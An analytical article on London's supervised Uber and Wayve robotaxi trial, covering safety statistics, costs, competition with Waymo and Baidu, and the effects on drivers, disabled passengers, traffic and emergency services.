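This reasoning supports Waymo more than Wayve, which has no large driverless record in any city and uses different software and sensors. Passengers can't infer from the safety of driverless Waymo cars that driverless Wayve cars are safe. Wayve has tested in London for years, so Khastgir's question about unfamiliar streets applies less to it, but there is no public evidence of how its software performed there.

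The companies answered their critics at the hearing on 24 June, which taxi drivers in the public gallery interrupted at least five times. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo said that its data had been "peer reviewed and independently verified" and showed that its cars made roads safer for walking and cycling. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign worried about cars pulling into cycle lanes to drop people off. In response, Loewenstein pointed to the cars' sensors, which see in every direction. Good sensors would help a car avoid a cyclist, but an operator could still choose a bad place to stop.

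Gates argued that tiredness, emotion, distraction or intoxication contributes to more than 88 per cent of accidents, and that Wayve's cars will never suffer from these. The cars wouldn't necessarily prevent 88 per cent of accidents, because software can still misread a scene, as Uber's did in Tempe, and learned driving systems can make errors that human drivers don't. Gates also said that the cars go "far beyond" the legal standard of a careful and competent driver, but government assessors have yet to test that claim.

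Officials have been less certain than either side. Before TfL licensed the cars, its commissioner, Andy Lord, told the London Assembly: "There could be potential safety benefits. There could be disbenefits. We don't know yet" (TaxiPoint). Uber concedes in a white paper on the transition to autonomous vehicles that current systems "still struggle with complex edge cases" and that it made mistakes in its early days (Uber (2026)). Sceptics cited in the London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* also object that autonomous cars have not driven enough miles for anyone to judge their safety.

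### What 15 cars can show in a year

If all 15 cars covered 150 miles a day for a year, they would drive 15 × 150 × 365 = 821,250 miles. That is generous, since 150 miles at London speeds takes more than ten hours and some cars will be in the workshop. If none of them killed anyone over that distance, how low could TfL conclude the risk of a fatal crash is?

Let λ be the true rate of deaths per mile and N the number of miles. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is

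e^(−λN)

The usual convention is to rule out any death rate that would produce a year without deaths less than 5 per cent of the time. At a rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−λN), which equals 0.05 when λN = ln 20, or about 3. So after N miles with no deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For 821,250 miles, the bound is about 3,650 deaths per billion miles. Britain had about 1,600 road deaths in 2024 on roughly 335 billion vehicle miles, or about 4.8 deaths per billion miles. The trial could therefore rule out only a death rate more than 750 times the national one. Average human drivers would have about a 99.6 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, and cars a hundred times as deadly would have about a two in three chance of doing so.

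To show with the same confidence that the cars were no deadlier than average, they would need to drive 625 million miles without killing anyone. Fifteen cars would take about 760 years to drive that far. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety* and got 275 million miles. The figure is lower because American roads are more dangerous. Waymo's 200 million miles would have been too few even with no deaths.

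Injury collisions are much more common, so they are more informative. London's police record roughly 23,000 a year over about 20 billion vehicle miles. A typical collision involves nearly two vehicles, so an average vehicle is in one about twice every million miles.

| | Deaths | Injury collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 4.8 per billion miles (Britain) | About 2 per million miles (London) |
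| Expected in 821,250 miles | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| 95% upper bound if there are none | 3,650 per billion miles | 3.7 per million miles |
| Clear miles needed to match the average | 625 million | 1.5 million |
| Time needed with 15 cars | 760 years | 22 months |

Average drivers would have about a 19 per cent chance of completing the trial without an injury collision, so a year without one would not prove the cars safer than average. Proving that they had 80 per cent fewer such collisions, as Waymo reports in America, would take at least 7.5 million miles without any, or about nine years. A larger fleet would shorten this time proportionally.

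The trial is better at revealing serious danger than at proving safety. If the cars were as safe as the average London vehicle, the chance of five or more injury collisions in the year would be only about 1 in 40. Five would therefore be a strong reason to stop and investigate, although investigators would need to know how many were the fault of other road users, such as a driver who hit a stationary trial car from behind.

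### What takeovers and near misses can add

All these calculations describe the software and the supervising driver together. To find out how the software would perform alone, engineers need to study the moments when the driver took over. If the driver took over once every 1,000 miles (a rate chosen for illustration), the trial would produce about 820 takeovers, enough to measure the rate to within about 7 per cent. If a software update halved that rate, a month of driving before the update and a month after would normally be enough to show the difference.

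A raw count of takeovers can mislead because it depends on the drivers as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over more often than complacent ones. A falling rate might mean that the software is improving or that the drivers have stopped paying attention, and research on vigilance gives good reason to check for both. Engineers can do this by replaying each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

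In 2020, Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona, almost all with a test driver in the car, that simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not stepped in. The cars had been in 18 actual collisions or contacts, most of them minor, and the simulations added 29 that would probably have happened without the drivers. Counting only actual collisions would therefore have missed well over half of the total. Wayve has the simulators to attempt the same analysis for London, and its confidence that the software would have coped with the van's doors suggests it may already have simulated that incident. The accuracy of the results would depend on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

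Near misses provide still more data because they happen far more often than injuries. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 10 metres behind a cyclist and gaining at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Engineers can count how often this time falls below a threshold, or how often the car passes a cyclist closer than the 1.5 metres the Highway Code recommends.

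Wayve could also supply the comparison with human drivers that the Assembly's sceptics say is missing. Its cars record the human drivers around them, and it has data from delivery vans on British roads. It could compare how closely its software and those drivers pass cyclists on the same streets at the same time of day, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Researchers would still have to establish that fewer close passes lead to fewer injuries, since a car that often brakes hard unnecessarily might have an excellent record with cyclists but keep getting hit from behind.

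Khastgir wants lessons from the supervised rides to shape the introduction of driverless ones. TfL has kept powers to monitor the trial, according to The Next Web. Its Vision Zero goal is to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from London's roads by 2041. TfL has not announced whether it will publish data on the trial's takeovers, near misses and mileage.

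## Who owns, pays for and competes with the service

Passengers in the London service book and pay through Uber, which also designed the cabin. Uber holds the operator's licence, so it is responsible to TfL for the bookings. Wayve's software drives the cars, which are Ford Mustangs. Ford doesn't appear to have any part in the service beyond building them. The companies have been less clear about who owns the cars and who employs the supervising drivers.

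### Who owns the cars and employs the drivers

The Next Web reported at the launch that Uber owns and operates the vehicles. Its article three months earlier, *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis*, described the partnership in the same terms. Both reports probably draw on Wayve's February 2026 announcement that Uber "will own and operate the fleet". That announcement described a plan for mass-produced Level 4 cars from "participating automakers". It listed Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis as investors, but not Ford.

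The companies described the London cars differently when TfL licensed them in August. Their statement, quoted by CleanTechnica, referred to "Wayve's vehicles" and, separately, to Uber's operator licence. TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* also describes the cars as Wayve's, although the headline wrongly calls the vehicle licences an operator's licence, which Uber already had. "Wayve's vehicles" could just mean cars that run Wayve's software. The launch announcement, reproduced at length in Leggett's *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (2026), names no owner.

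Wayve most likely owns or leases the Mustangs, since it was already testing the same model. Uber will most likely own the larger fleets planned for later, which will include the Nissan Leaf. The companies intend to bring the Leaf to London after starting in Tokyo. An earlier plan also included a separate fleet operator, according to *Wayve and Uber plan London robotaxi launch*, a news report from June 2025.

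Reports also differ on who employs the drivers. newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) refers to "Wayve's safety drivers", who already held private hire licences. The Associated Press captioned its photograph of a man at the wheel "an Uber driver", which could describe anyone who carries Uber's passengers. Wayve employs people to do similar work, and has advertised for safety operators with at least eight years' driving experience to work 40 hours a week from its office near King's Cross, on shifts starting at 06:30 or 14:30 (Wayve). The advert covers testing and doesn't mention Uber trips, but it makes Wayve the more probable employer. Neither company appears to have confirmed this.

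Who owns the cars and employs the supervising drivers affects who bears the cost when there are few passengers. Uber's ordinary drivers supply their own cars and earn money when they carry passengers. A supervising driver's salary and most of the car's costs stay the same with or without a passenger.

### Wayve's investors and Uber's conditional money

Wayve can afford to run the service when there are few riders. In February it raised $1.2 billion in a Series D, its fourth main round of investment. The venture capital firms Eclipse and Balderton and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the round, and Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Uber also took part. The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion including the new money, so its investors received about 14 per cent of the company.

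Wayve said it had secured $1.5 billion in total, including further money that Uber will invest as Wayve's robotaxis reach certain milestones. The announcement gives no separate figure for Uber's further investment, but the gap between the two totals suggests up to $300 million. The companies have not published the milestones, which could be launches in particular cities, numbers of cars or the first driverless rides. Each would give Wayve a different incentive. A payment that depended on removing the supervising driver by a fixed date would deserve more scrutiny from a safety regulator than one for opening a supervised service.

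By June Wayve had extended the round with investments from the chip companies AMD, Arm and Qualcomm. According to Wayve's profile on the recruitment site Simplify, the three invested a total of $60 million in April.

In February, Uber and Wayve planned to extend their service to more than ten markets, and by September the plan covered twelve, starting with London. Tokyo is next, and the companies have scheduled a pilot there in the Nissan Leaf for late 2026. In their September announcement they gave the date as "later this year", although The Next Web wrote the same day as if the pilot were already running. Nissan is designing the Tokyo car with "fully redundant systems", meaning that a backup takes over if a vital part fails, which matters more in a car with nobody at the wheel than in a supervised one.

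Robotaxis are only one of Wayve's intended sources of income. It also licenses its software to carmakers, and expects cars with a hands-off version to be on sale from 2027. Kendall said in February that autonomy "will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone". If he is right, the London service may be worth more to Wayve as a demonstration for carmakers than for its fares.

### Why a supervised ride saves no money

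The cost of a trip, C, can be written as

C = w/n + v + s + r

Here w is the driver's hourly cost and n is the number of trips the car completes in an hour. The other terms are costs per trip: v for the vehicle, s for the sensors and onboard computer, and r for support, such as customer service and engineers. An ordinary Uber ride needs a driver and a vehicle, but no self-driving sensors and little support from engineers. A supervised ride keeps the driver and adds to the other costs, so at the same wage and number of trips per hour it must cost more than an ordinary one. Cheaper insurance could offset some of the difference, but insurers would first need evidence that the cars crash less.

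The Next Web estimated that a car with a paid driver costs roughly as much to run as a normal minicab. That estimate is probably a little low. Uber and Wayve have not published their costs, so the following example uses assumptions for all but two figures, which are published. Wayve's *Driver* (2025), an advert for a safety operator, lists a salary of 39,375, presumably in pounds, which is about £19 an hour. Curry puts Uber's usual share of a fare at about 25 per cent.

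- The driver costs £24 an hour once the employer has paid for national insurance, a pension and holidays.
- The car makes 1.5 trips an hour for eight hours, or 12 trips a day.
- The vehicle costs £48 a day, including depreciation, insurance, charging and cleaning.
- Sensors and the computer cost £12 a day, and support costs £24.
- The average fare is £18. If Uber keeps a quarter, £13.50 is left for everything else.

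With these figures, each trip costs £23, including £16 for the driver, and the service loses £5 before Uber takes its share. To break even on £13.50 a trip, the car would have to complete about 2.6 trips an hour, or one every 23 minutes including the drive to each pickup. Trips that short would usually bring in less than £18.

If 15 cars each made 12 trips a day, they would lose a total of £900 a day, or about £330,000 a year. That is less than a thousandth of what Wayve raised in February. The companies can easily afford to charge ordinary fares during the trial, so those fares aren't evidence of what the technology costs.

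### What would change without the driver

Driverless cars still need remote workers to watch over the fleet and help stuck cars, and depot staff to take over jobs such as checking cabins and recovering broken-down cars. If one remote worker costs £24 an hour and looks after k cars, each making 1.5 trips an hour, the cost per trip is £24/(1.5k), or £16/k. The table also doubles the cost of support, and doubles the cost of sensors and computers to allow for backups.

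| Assumed cost per trip | Supervised | Driverless, 2 cars per remote worker | Driverless, 5 cars | Driverless, 10 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | £16.00 | – | – | – |
| Remote worker | – | £8.00 | £3.20 | £1.60 |
| Vehicle | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Sensors and computer | £1.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Support and depot | £2.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Total | £23.00 | £18.00 | £13.20 | £11.60 |

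Even without a driver in the car, a service with one remote worker for every two cars would spend the whole fare and leave nothing for Uber. It would need about five cars per worker to cover its costs from £13.50. If support cost £2 more per trip, each worker would have to look after 11 cars. How often the cars need remote help could affect the service's finances as much as the price of the sensors.

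Driverless cars also have an advantage when demand is low. An hour without a passenger costs £24 in wages if someone is at the wheel and very little if nobody is. Longer working days alone are a weaker argument for driverless cars, because two supervising drivers can already cover a car from early morning until nearly midnight.

The example leaves out the cost of developing the software, which a company has to recover across all the trips it sells, and any charges from TfL. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, has told the London Assembly that TfL must be able to enforce the rules on commercial robotaxis and "recover those costs", according to TaxiPoint's *Who should control London’s robocabs?*.

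Passengers may not benefit from the savings. Uber and Wayve have not disclosed how they divide each fare, and Curry suggests Uber could ask for much more than a quarter of it once there is no driver to pay. Waymo has promised "competitive" prices in London, but its officials added that it can often "demand more premium pricing", according to Fortune. Fares are more likely to fall if several driverless car companies compete for passengers in London.

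### Uber's many suppliers

Uber tried to build its own driving software but gave up in 2020, when it sold the unit responsible for the Tempe crash. It now buys access to other companies' software. Its partners include Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, Motional in Las Vegas, Avride in Dallas and the Chinese company WeRide in Dubai. Zoox, which makes its own robotaxis, agreed in March to offer rides through Uber in Las Vegas and later in Los Angeles. The Irish Times reported that Uber aims to have robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026. The day before the London launch, Uber announced about 3,300 job cuts to free money for other spending.

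Having several suppliers protects Uber if one fails and helps it negotiate fares, because a developer that asks for too much in one city could lose the next to a competitor. Uber's human drivers also help it handle changes in demand. A company with only robotaxis must either buy enough cars for Friday night and leave many idle on Tuesday morning, or make passengers wait on Fridays. Uber can keep a smaller number of robotaxis busy and use human drivers to cover the peaks.

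The strategy has two weaknesses. First, owning robotaxi fleets would require a lot of capital, which Uber avoided spending on cars for most of its history because its drivers brought their own. At an assumed £60,000 for each equipped car, 1,000 cars would cost £60 million upfront. Second, a successful developer may not need Uber to supply passengers.

Waymo is the main example of a company that both works and competes with Uber. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber supplies the passengers and Waymo supplies the driving, so both gain from each trip. In London, Waymo plans to take bookings through its own app, with Moove helping to run the fleet (Waymo (2025)). Uber loses a fare whenever one of its passengers books through that app instead. Waymo also works with Lyft, Uber's American rival. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reports that Waymo's Nashville service became available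 through Lyft in late August or early September.

Waymo has completed more than 20 million trips, which is good evidence that people will book directly with a robotaxi company if its cars are easy to get. Uber's advantage in London is that its customers already have the app and can travel with a human driver when no Wayve car is free.

Wayve depends on Uber for robotaxi passengers in London, but its software can go into cars from several manufacturers, and most of those cars would never appear in Uber's app. Through its investment in Wayve, Uber has a share in that business too.

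### Waymo's larger fleet

Waymo has far more cars in London than Uber and Wayve have in service, but it doesn't yet carry the public. *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London* (Stonham, 2026) reports that Waymo first announced its plan for driverless rides there in October 2025 and had cars on the city's roads by early January. The London Assembly (2026) put the fleet at 100 vehicles in June, all with a driver at the wheel and no passengers.

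If TfL and the government allowed all 100 of Waymo's cars to carry passengers, and each made 12 trips a day, Waymo could provide 1,200 rides a day, compared with 180 from Wayve's 15 cars. The permit may well allow fewer cars, but Waymo already has trained staff, depots and 100 working cars in the city, so it could expand quickly once it had permission.

Waymo planned to start a passenger pilot in London in April 2026 and a commercial service in September, but it missed both dates. In the US, however, it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September and in Las Vegas two weeks later. Waymo can clearly launch in new cities, so the obstacle in London is probably permission, preparation for London's streets, or both.

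Wayve had more to gain than Waymo from launching with a driver in each car, because it had never run a public robotaxi service anywhere, while Waymo already has plenty of evidence that its cars can carry the public. Waymo might have carried paying passengers sooner if it had followed Uber and Wayve in applying for private hire licences and keeping a driver in each car, but it would have had to pay for drivers that its American services do without.

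### Baidu, Freenow and Lyft

The third group, Baidu and Freenow, is at an earlier stage. Baidu supplies the cars and software under its Apollo Go brand, and Freenow is a taxi-booking app that Lyft owns. TaxiPoint reported in July that their trials had begun in Brent, in north-west London. The Irish Times described them in September as early tests without passengers, similar to Waymo's. TaxiPoint expected wider commercial services in London only from 2027. Neither Baidu nor Freenow appears to have published the size of the London fleet.

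| | Uber and Wayve | Waymo | Baidu and Freenow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking app | Uber | Waymo | Freenow |
| Cars in London | 12 to 15 in service (September) | About 100 in testing (June) | Not published |
| Paying passengers | Since 3 September, with a supervising driver | None by September | None by September |
| Formal application for a driverless permit | None by mid-October | None by mid-October | None by mid-October |

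Baidu could also supply Uber in London. Uber and Lyft have partnerships with Baidu, and the trade publication Traffic Technology Today reported in April that Uber planned to launch in Britain with Wayve and Baidu. By October, however, Baidu's only partner on record for London was Freenow. If Uber does add Baidu's cars, Wayve will have to compete with Baidu for passengers on Uber's app, which introduced Wayve to the public.

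Tesla is a more doubtful competitor. Stonham mentioned reports in January that Tesla was aiming to launch in London in June, but it was not among the prospective operators in October.

Uber and Wayve's early start gives them experience with London passengers and with TfL, which may help when they apply for a permit. But Waymo could be first with driverless rides, and its long record in the US may give it more evidence to support its application. Uber would then be paying for someone in the front seat of every Wayve car while competing with a service that has no drivers to pay.

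## What the service could mean for drivers, passengers and streets

In the cost example above, the supervising driver accounts for £16 of a £23 trip. Removing the driver would save the operator much of that money, at the expense of someone who drives for a living. The passenger would lose the only person in the car who could load a wheelchair or notice that they had fallen ill. Fifteen supervised cars can't provide evidence of these effects, so most of it comes from American cities, and some consists only of calculations.

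### Drivers' work and pay

London has over 106,000 licensed private hire drivers, according to Highways News' *Urgent action demanded to save London’s black cabs*. With black-cab drivers, the total is more than 120,000. GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* puts the UK total at more than 380,000 taxi and private hire drivers. A petition by the IWGB, a union that organises private hire drivers, gives lower figures of 100,000 in London and 300,000 nationally, which may exclude black cabs (IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026)). Many licence holders drive part-time, so these figures overstate the number of full-time jobs.

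The supervised service threatens very few drivers' jobs, because each Wayve car needs a licensed private hire driver. If the 15 cars ran two shifts a day, seven days a week, the companies would need 42 drivers working five shifts a week. But a fare that would have gone to a driver with their own car now pays for a supervising driver, who is probably on Wayve's payroll.

Driverless cars would reduce the amount of driving work. According to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026), Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week with just over 3,000 cars. That is about 24 rides per car per day, compared with 12 for the human driver in the cost example. At those rates, 1,000 driverless cars would do the work of 2,000 full-time drivers. With one remote worker for every five cars and two shifts a day, those cars would need 400 remote workers, plus depot staff.

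Two thousand licences is less than 2 per cent of London's private hire total. The IWGB warns that driverless cars will destroy "100,000s of jobs". Losses on that scale could happen eventually, but not during a pilot, because replacing 106,000 full-time drivers would take about 53,000 cars, more than 17 times Waymo's American fleet.

Drivers can lose income long before they lose their jobs. Suppose a driver makes 12 trips a day, keeps £13.50 from each and spends £48 a day on the car, as in the earlier example. That leaves £114. If robotaxis take one trip in ten, the driver's takings fall by £16.20. The car costs almost as much as before, so the driver is left with about £98, 14 per cent less. Making up the difference would take almost another hour of work each day.

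Fares could also fall. If a driverless operator undercut Uber, Uber might reduce its ordinary fares to keep passengers, and its drivers would earn less per trip. But the price comparison company Obi found in spring 2025 that Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco cost on average 30 to 40 per cent more than Uber's and Lyft's.

Even so, Waymo accounts for about one in four ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, according to 2025 estimates cited by the Assembly. The Assembly adds that this surpasses the market share of Uber and Lyft, but Waymo can't have overtaken both, because those two companies share most of the other three-quarters. Human drivers would have lost a quarter of their trips if the total number had stayed the same, but none if Waymo had attracted enough new passengers to enlarge the market by a third.

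No published study appears to isolate the effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings. Researchers could compare the change in drivers' hourly earnings in San Francisco after Waymo expanded there with the change over the same period in a similar city without robotaxis. Uber has the data to do this for its own drivers.

London's experience with ride-hailing apps is the closest local precedent. Elly Baker, then chair of the Assembly's Transport Committee, said that the growth in private hire drivers had caused "extreme competition for fares" and led drivers to work longer days, Highways News reported. Competition from robotaxis could have the same effect. However, while drivers can leave the trade when fares are low, an operator that has already bought a car has a strong reason to keep it running.

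The unions disagree about what to do. The IWGB wants the Mayor and TfL to stop the rollout. It argues that the companies are already planning for drivers to lose their jobs, and that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after costs. GMB, a larger union that Uber has recognised since 2021, wants the government and TfL to plan for retraining and redeployment before driverless services begin (GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", who are entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay but not redundancy pay, so they have good reason to want a plan in advance.

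Black-cab drivers have some protection, because robotaxis cannot pick up passengers who hail them in the street. But their numbers were already falling. In an October 2025 letter, the London Assembly committee blamed the "steep decline" on slow responses by TfL and the government to ride-hailing apps.

Uber says it will need human drivers for years because they cover peaks in demand that a small robotaxi fleet cannot. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in September 2025 that Uber would have more human drivers over the following five to seven years because the business was growing, but that robotaxis displacing drivers would become a real problem in 10 to 15 years. His forecast is for Uber's total number of drivers worldwide, so it does not rule out earlier job losses in the first cities to get large robotaxi fleets.

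Mayor Sadiq Khan has avoided predicting how many jobs London will lose. In December 2025 he said there was no real evidence yet of how automated services would affect taxi use, but accepted that they could attract passengers from taxis and minicabs. He added that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods" (Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*). In a later answer reported by TaxiPoint (2026), he called the scale and timing uncertain and pointed to TfL's 2025 action plan for the trade, which aims to halt the decline in taxi drivers.

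In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee urged TfL to seek "a fair transition and funding" for private hire drivers, who had told the committee they were "desperately worried". TfL has some bargaining power because Parliament set no criteria for its consent. It could ask operators to help pay for retraining, but neither TfL nor the government appears to have committed any money. Baker, now Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, went further than the committee and said London must not be afraid "to say no to robocabs".

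### The government's estimate of 38,000 jobs

When the government brought the pilots forward in June 2025, it said that self-driving vehicles could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. The figures appear to come from a 2020 forecast by the Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre. The Catapult predicted that the British market for connected and autonomous vehicles would be worth £41.7 billion in 2035.

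The £42 billion market forecast counts expected customer spending, including on imported vehicles, so it doesn't measure extra national output. It also covered private cars and vans. EconoTimes therefore overstates the benefit of the pilot scheme by attributing to it a similar government projection of thousands of jobs and billions of pounds. The pilots could help the industry grow, but would account for only part of any gain.

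The 38,000 jobs are in making the vehicles and their technology. The figure does not appear to account for jobs that drivers would lose. If one in ten of the UK's 380,000 taxi and private hire drivers lost a full-time job, that would cancel out the gain, even without any losses among bus, lorry or delivery van drivers.

Wolmar, the sceptical transport writer, dismisses the source as "some hapless consultancy report" and complains that ministers never explained where the jobs would come from. His criticism of the ministers is fair, but a gross figure can still be useful. If driverless cars are coming anyway, drivers will lose work whether the software comes from London or California, and Britain will be better off if it gets some of the new engineering jobs. That is an argument for supporting Wayve, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole will gain jobs.

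In its call for evidence, the London Assembly committee cited two other, very different estimates: a forecast by the motor industry's trade body of a "£66bn prize by 2040", and a Telegraph headline warning of a million job losses. They are hard to compare because one is about money and the other is about jobs. A useful estimate would count jobs gained and lost over the same period and show where they were, since a new software job in King's Cross would do little to help a 55-year-old minicab driver in Newham.

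### Wheelchairs and guide dogs

Wheelchair users can travel in a Wayve Mustang, with a folding wheelchair in the boot, only if they can move to a car seat. Every black cab in London has to be wheelchair accessible, so passengers who switched to Mustangs would be moving to a less accessible fleet. Caroline Russell points out in the Transport Committee's report that none of the vehicles on trial in London is wheelchair accessible, and that operators plan to run them without a driver to help.

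The supervising driver can fold the wheelchair and lift it into the boot. Without a driver, a passenger travelling alone might be unable to do this, and so unable to use the same car they can use today. Rensa Gaunt of the disabled people's organisation Inclusion London said that many disabled people also rely on drivers to help them find the car, carry luggage or use a ramp (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). Gaunt fears a repeat of what happened on the railways, where operators cut staff and assistance became harder to get.

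But some drivers refuse to take disabled passengers. Gaunt described drivers who wrongfully refuse guide dogs and leave passengers stranded, and called removing that risk "an exciting prospect". British law already forbids such refusals unless the driver has a medical exemption, but the passenger has to complain afterwards and prove what happened. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University in Indiana, has seen drivers turn away wheelchair users who could fold their own chairs and get into the car unaided.

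Williams doubts that driverless services will necessarily solve this, because an operator would still have to guarantee that its cars accept guide dogs. A company could also discourage dog owners, for example by charging them for cleaning. However, a rule that applies to every car is easier to check and enforce than one that depends on thousands of drivers.

Williams also objects more broadly that companies respond to criticism by citing the benefits for disabled people, when the real problem is that public transport is inaccessible. Williams calls this tactic the "disability diversion", but accepts that some people would still need a car for the first or last part of a journey even if every station had a lift. London could both pay for lifts and require accessible robotaxis. The objection matters most if TfL treats the promise of accessible robotaxis as a reason to delay improvements to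 stations and buses.

Disabled people outside the car face a different risk. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer, told Giles that driverless systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. Giles gives no error rate, but the mistake could be dangerous because a system that expects a bicycle's speed and path may predict a wheelchair user's movements badly. In Tempe in 2018, Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg's path while it switched between classifications. Wayve's network may not put each road user into a named category, but it could still treat a wheelchair like a bicycle if its training data contained few wheelchair users. Wayve could test this by filming wheelchair users on crossings and measuring when its software brakes.

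In a national survey, 70.2 per cent of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with wheelchair ramps and audio and visual navigation support, and 11.5 per cent considered accessibility unimportant (Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*). Respondents didn't have to say whether they would pay higher fares for these features.

Operators could serve wheelchair users with purpose-built cars, or send an accessible vehicle with a human driver, as Uber does through its Access service. The second option is cheaper but can leave wheelchair users waiting longer than other passengers. The committee wants TfL to require applicants to submit clear accessibility plans. TfL could set a measurable standard by requiring operators to publish waiting times for both accessible and ordinary vehicles.

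### Illness, assault and coercion

If a passenger collapses in a minicab, the driver can call 999, drive to a hospital or flag down help. In a driverless car, someone has to notice the collapse first. A remote worker could watch through a cabin camera, but not continuously if they are responsible for five or ten cars. Software might detect that a passenger had slumped over, but it would have to distinguish someone unconscious from someone asleep.

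Assault is harder to deal with, because stopping the car may make things worse. In San Francisco in September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed stopped because it could not drive on without hitting them. A human driver might have reversed or shouted at them. If the attacker is in the car, driving to a police station may be the best response, but somebody has to make that decision, and the attacker must not be able to cancel it from the app.

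A trafficker might order a car for a frightened teenager, or a violent partner might send one to bring someone home, and either trip can look ordinary. A human driver might notice that the passenger was crying. A camera could record this, but the footage would help only if someone reviewed it in time.

A driverless car removes the risk that the driver will assault the passenger. TfL checks drivers' criminal records because of that risk, and some passengers will feel safer alone. Nobody can yet compare passenger safety with and without a driver in London, because no driverless service exists there. To make that comparison, operators would have to publish reported assaults and medical emergencies per 100,000 trips, and TfL would need the same figures for minicabs.

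The committee said it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers from assault, medical emergencies or coercion, and wants applicants to give TfL clear plans. Constant monitoring may be the most effective protection, but it means a company films people throughout their journeys, and Londoners do not much trust these companies with their personal data.

### How empty cars add traffic

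Unlike most private cars, a taxi or robotaxi has to travel empty between passengers, and sometimes to a depot to charge. In 2019 the consultancy Fehr & Peers, working for Uber and Lyft, found that between 38 and 46 per cent of the two companies' miles in six American city regions were driven without a passenger.

Suppose 1,000 driverless cars in London each make 24 trips a day, driving 3 miles with a passenger and 2 miles empty on each trip. The effect on traffic depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise. The table assumes a third of them would have taken a minicab with the same empty mileage, a third would have driven themselves, and a third would have used public transport, walked or stayed at home.

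| Passenger's alternative | Robotaxi trips a day | Robotaxi miles per trip | Miles replaced per trip | Extra miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicab | 8,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Own car | 8,000 | 5 | 3 | 16,000 |
| Public transport, walking or no trip | 8,000 | 5 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | | | 56,000 |

The fleet would add 56,000 vehicle miles a day, more than two-thirds of them from people who would not otherwise have used a car. This is about 0.1 per cent of London's traffic, so a pilot with a few hundred cars would make no visible difference across the city. Ten thousand cars would add about 1 per cent. The Mayor's Transport Strategy aims to cut traffic by 10 to 15 per cent and have Londoners make 80 per cent of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, so even a 1 per cent rise would go against its aims. The extra miles would probably be concentrated in central London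 and at busy times, when a few more cars cause the most delay.

Operators earn nothing from empty miles, so they have a financial reason to reduce them. A driverless car can also park and wait without anyone losing pay. But kerb space in central London is scarce and expensive, and if driving around costs less than parking, an empty car may keep moving. London's congestion charge would do little to prevent this, because it is a flat daily fee and the operator pays no more if the car circles all afternoon. The fee is £18 before discounts, or 75p a trip for a car that makes 24 trips a day. A charge per mile, with a higher rate for empty miles, would address the problem directly.

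Wright supports the committee's call for compulsory reports on empty miles as part of a wider effort to make the services fit the Mayor's strategy. Reporting would take little extra work, because the cars already record where they are and whether they have a passenger. To interpret the results, TfL would also need comparable data on minicabs and a survey asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

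### Stopped cars, buses and ambulances

A robotaxi that hesitates can cause more delay than its mileage suggests. If it blocks a lane for two minutes in front of a bus carrying 60 people, they lose two hours in total, and passengers further along the route wait longer too. Wolmar reports that Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, told the Assembly that congestion had increased in the city and blamed much of it on overcautious cars. Tumlin had to manage the consequences, but his evidence doesn't show how much of the increase robotaxis caused, and traffic was also recovering from the pandemic during those years.

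Wolmar doubts that the cars can cope with central London. Hundreds of people cross the road outside Holborn station throughout the day, and he argues that a cautious car "will simply never get through the crowds". People might also stop the cars for fun by standing in front of them. "Never" is probably too strong, because developers can train a car to edge forward, as Wayve's already does at blind junctions. But they can't remove the delay just by making the car bolder, because a car that pushes through a crowd may frighten people or hit someone.

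By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Some of the cars belonged to Cruise, whose robotaxi business has since closed, so the figure is a poor guide to Waymo's current performance. But a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance during the city's power cut in December 2025, and the IWGB cites a July 2026 Reuters report in which US officials identified a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders.

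Human drivers block ambulances too, so a fair comparison would count delays per thousand emergency journeys. Driverless cars have a particular weakness in responding to police officers and firefighters, who often direct traffic with gestures and shouted instructions. The Wayve car that failed to respond to a construction worker in Detroit had a supervisor to take over. If a car had no supervisor, a police officer would have to contact the operator or find another way to move it.

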